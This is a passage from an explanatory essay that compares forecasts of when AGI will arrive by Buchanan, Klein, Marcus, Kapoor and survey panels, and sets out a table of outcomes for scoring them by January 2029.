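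Kapoor and colleagues have also begun to look for ways around the obstacles to adoption. Someone who hears that AI will soon cure most diseases may reply that clinical trials take years. They think the next step is to ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might work differently. Klein had made a similar point to Cowen in March 2025. If governments take this advice, adoption will speed up, and the slow timetable in the original essay will become less likely to hold.

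### Buchanan and Klein since the interview

Buchanan has not backed away from expecting fast progress, but his later statements are vaguer about dates. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that one of the most important open questions was "just how good AI is going to get and when". This was more modest than his forecast to Klein of what would arrive by January 2029, though he said in the same answer that progress seemed to be accelerating. He also said he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence.

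On 4 May 2026, Buchanan published an article in *The New York Times* with Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI. In the opening, reproduced in FAI's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), they wrote that it is "not hype" to call AI one of the most significant technologies in the history of the species. They recalled that AI could barely write a coherent paragraph when Biden took office, and said that it now outscored human experts on many tests. They expected AI to get much better and to help researchers design its successors. These views are consistent with thinking that AGI will take until 2035.

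The article is more revealing about policy. The authors warned of immediate risks to national security and said AI could overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government. They wanted tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits for the most advanced models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Fourteen months after urging humility on Klein, Buchanan had apparently learned enough to want much more than the reporting and voluntary testing of the Biden years, and a Republican appointee agreed with him.

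Klein has continued to discuss AGI, including its promise and risks on the podcast *The Last Invention*, which Longview's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* introduces. It is unclear whether he still holds to his forecast of two to three years. If he does, he'll know fairly soon whether the two-year estimate was right.

### Other forecasts

Forecasters who explicitly define AGI tend to give later dates. Lee (2026) compares several of these forecasts in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median date was 2050.

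That is a long way from 2029, partly because the definitions differ. A system could meet Buchanan's definition by matching the typical lawyer and the typical bookkeeper, even if it couldn't beat the best of either and cost ten times as much as they do. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Forecasters were nine years off about the Riemann hypothesis a week before the result, so they may be expecting other advances too late as well. But AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, so they may not be making the same mistake about bookkeeping.

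The forecast in the title comes from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it. Benaich scores his own predictions, which is rare. He counted two of the ten he made the year before as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### What would settle it by January 2029

The table uses the blind comparison with professionals suggested earlier, across several hundred kinds of computer work.

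| Outcome by 20 January 2029 | Buchanan | Marcus | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches professionals in nine kinds of work out of ten, including jobs that last for months | Right | Badly wrong if it happens by March 2028; wrong in spirit if later | Wrong about the "chasm"; may still be right about slow adoption |
| AI matches them in about seven out of ten, and fails mostly at long or vague jobs | Wrong by his definition; close on "something like AGI" | Right about the date | Mostly right |
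| AI is superhuman in mathematics and code, and matches them in half or fewer | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Employers replace a large share of office staff within two years | Supported, but not proved | Hard to square with his doubts about reliability | Wrong about the pace of change |

If AGI appeared in the autumn of 2028, both Buchanan and Marcus would be right about their dates, because Marcus all but ruled out its arrival only through March 2028. His reasons would still look poor, since he had expected slow and difficult progress.

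AGI's arrival would also count far more heavily against Marcus than its failure to arrive would count against Buchanan. Suppose, with invented figures, that Buchanan gave AGI a 60% chance by some date and Marcus gave it 2%. If it arrives by then, Buchanan will have thought the outcome 30 times as likely as Marcus did. If it doesn't, Marcus will have thought that outcome only about two and a half times as likely as Buchanan did (98% against 40%).

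Unreleased models could make the forecast hard to score. Buchanan predicted that a system would exist, not that the public could use it, and the public couldn't use the model behind OpenAI's October results. In January 2029, a lab could have a system that meets his definition but withhold it for safety or profit. Outsiders would then have to take the company's word for it, unless government testers had been allowed to try the system on more routine work than mathematics, such as six months of an office job.
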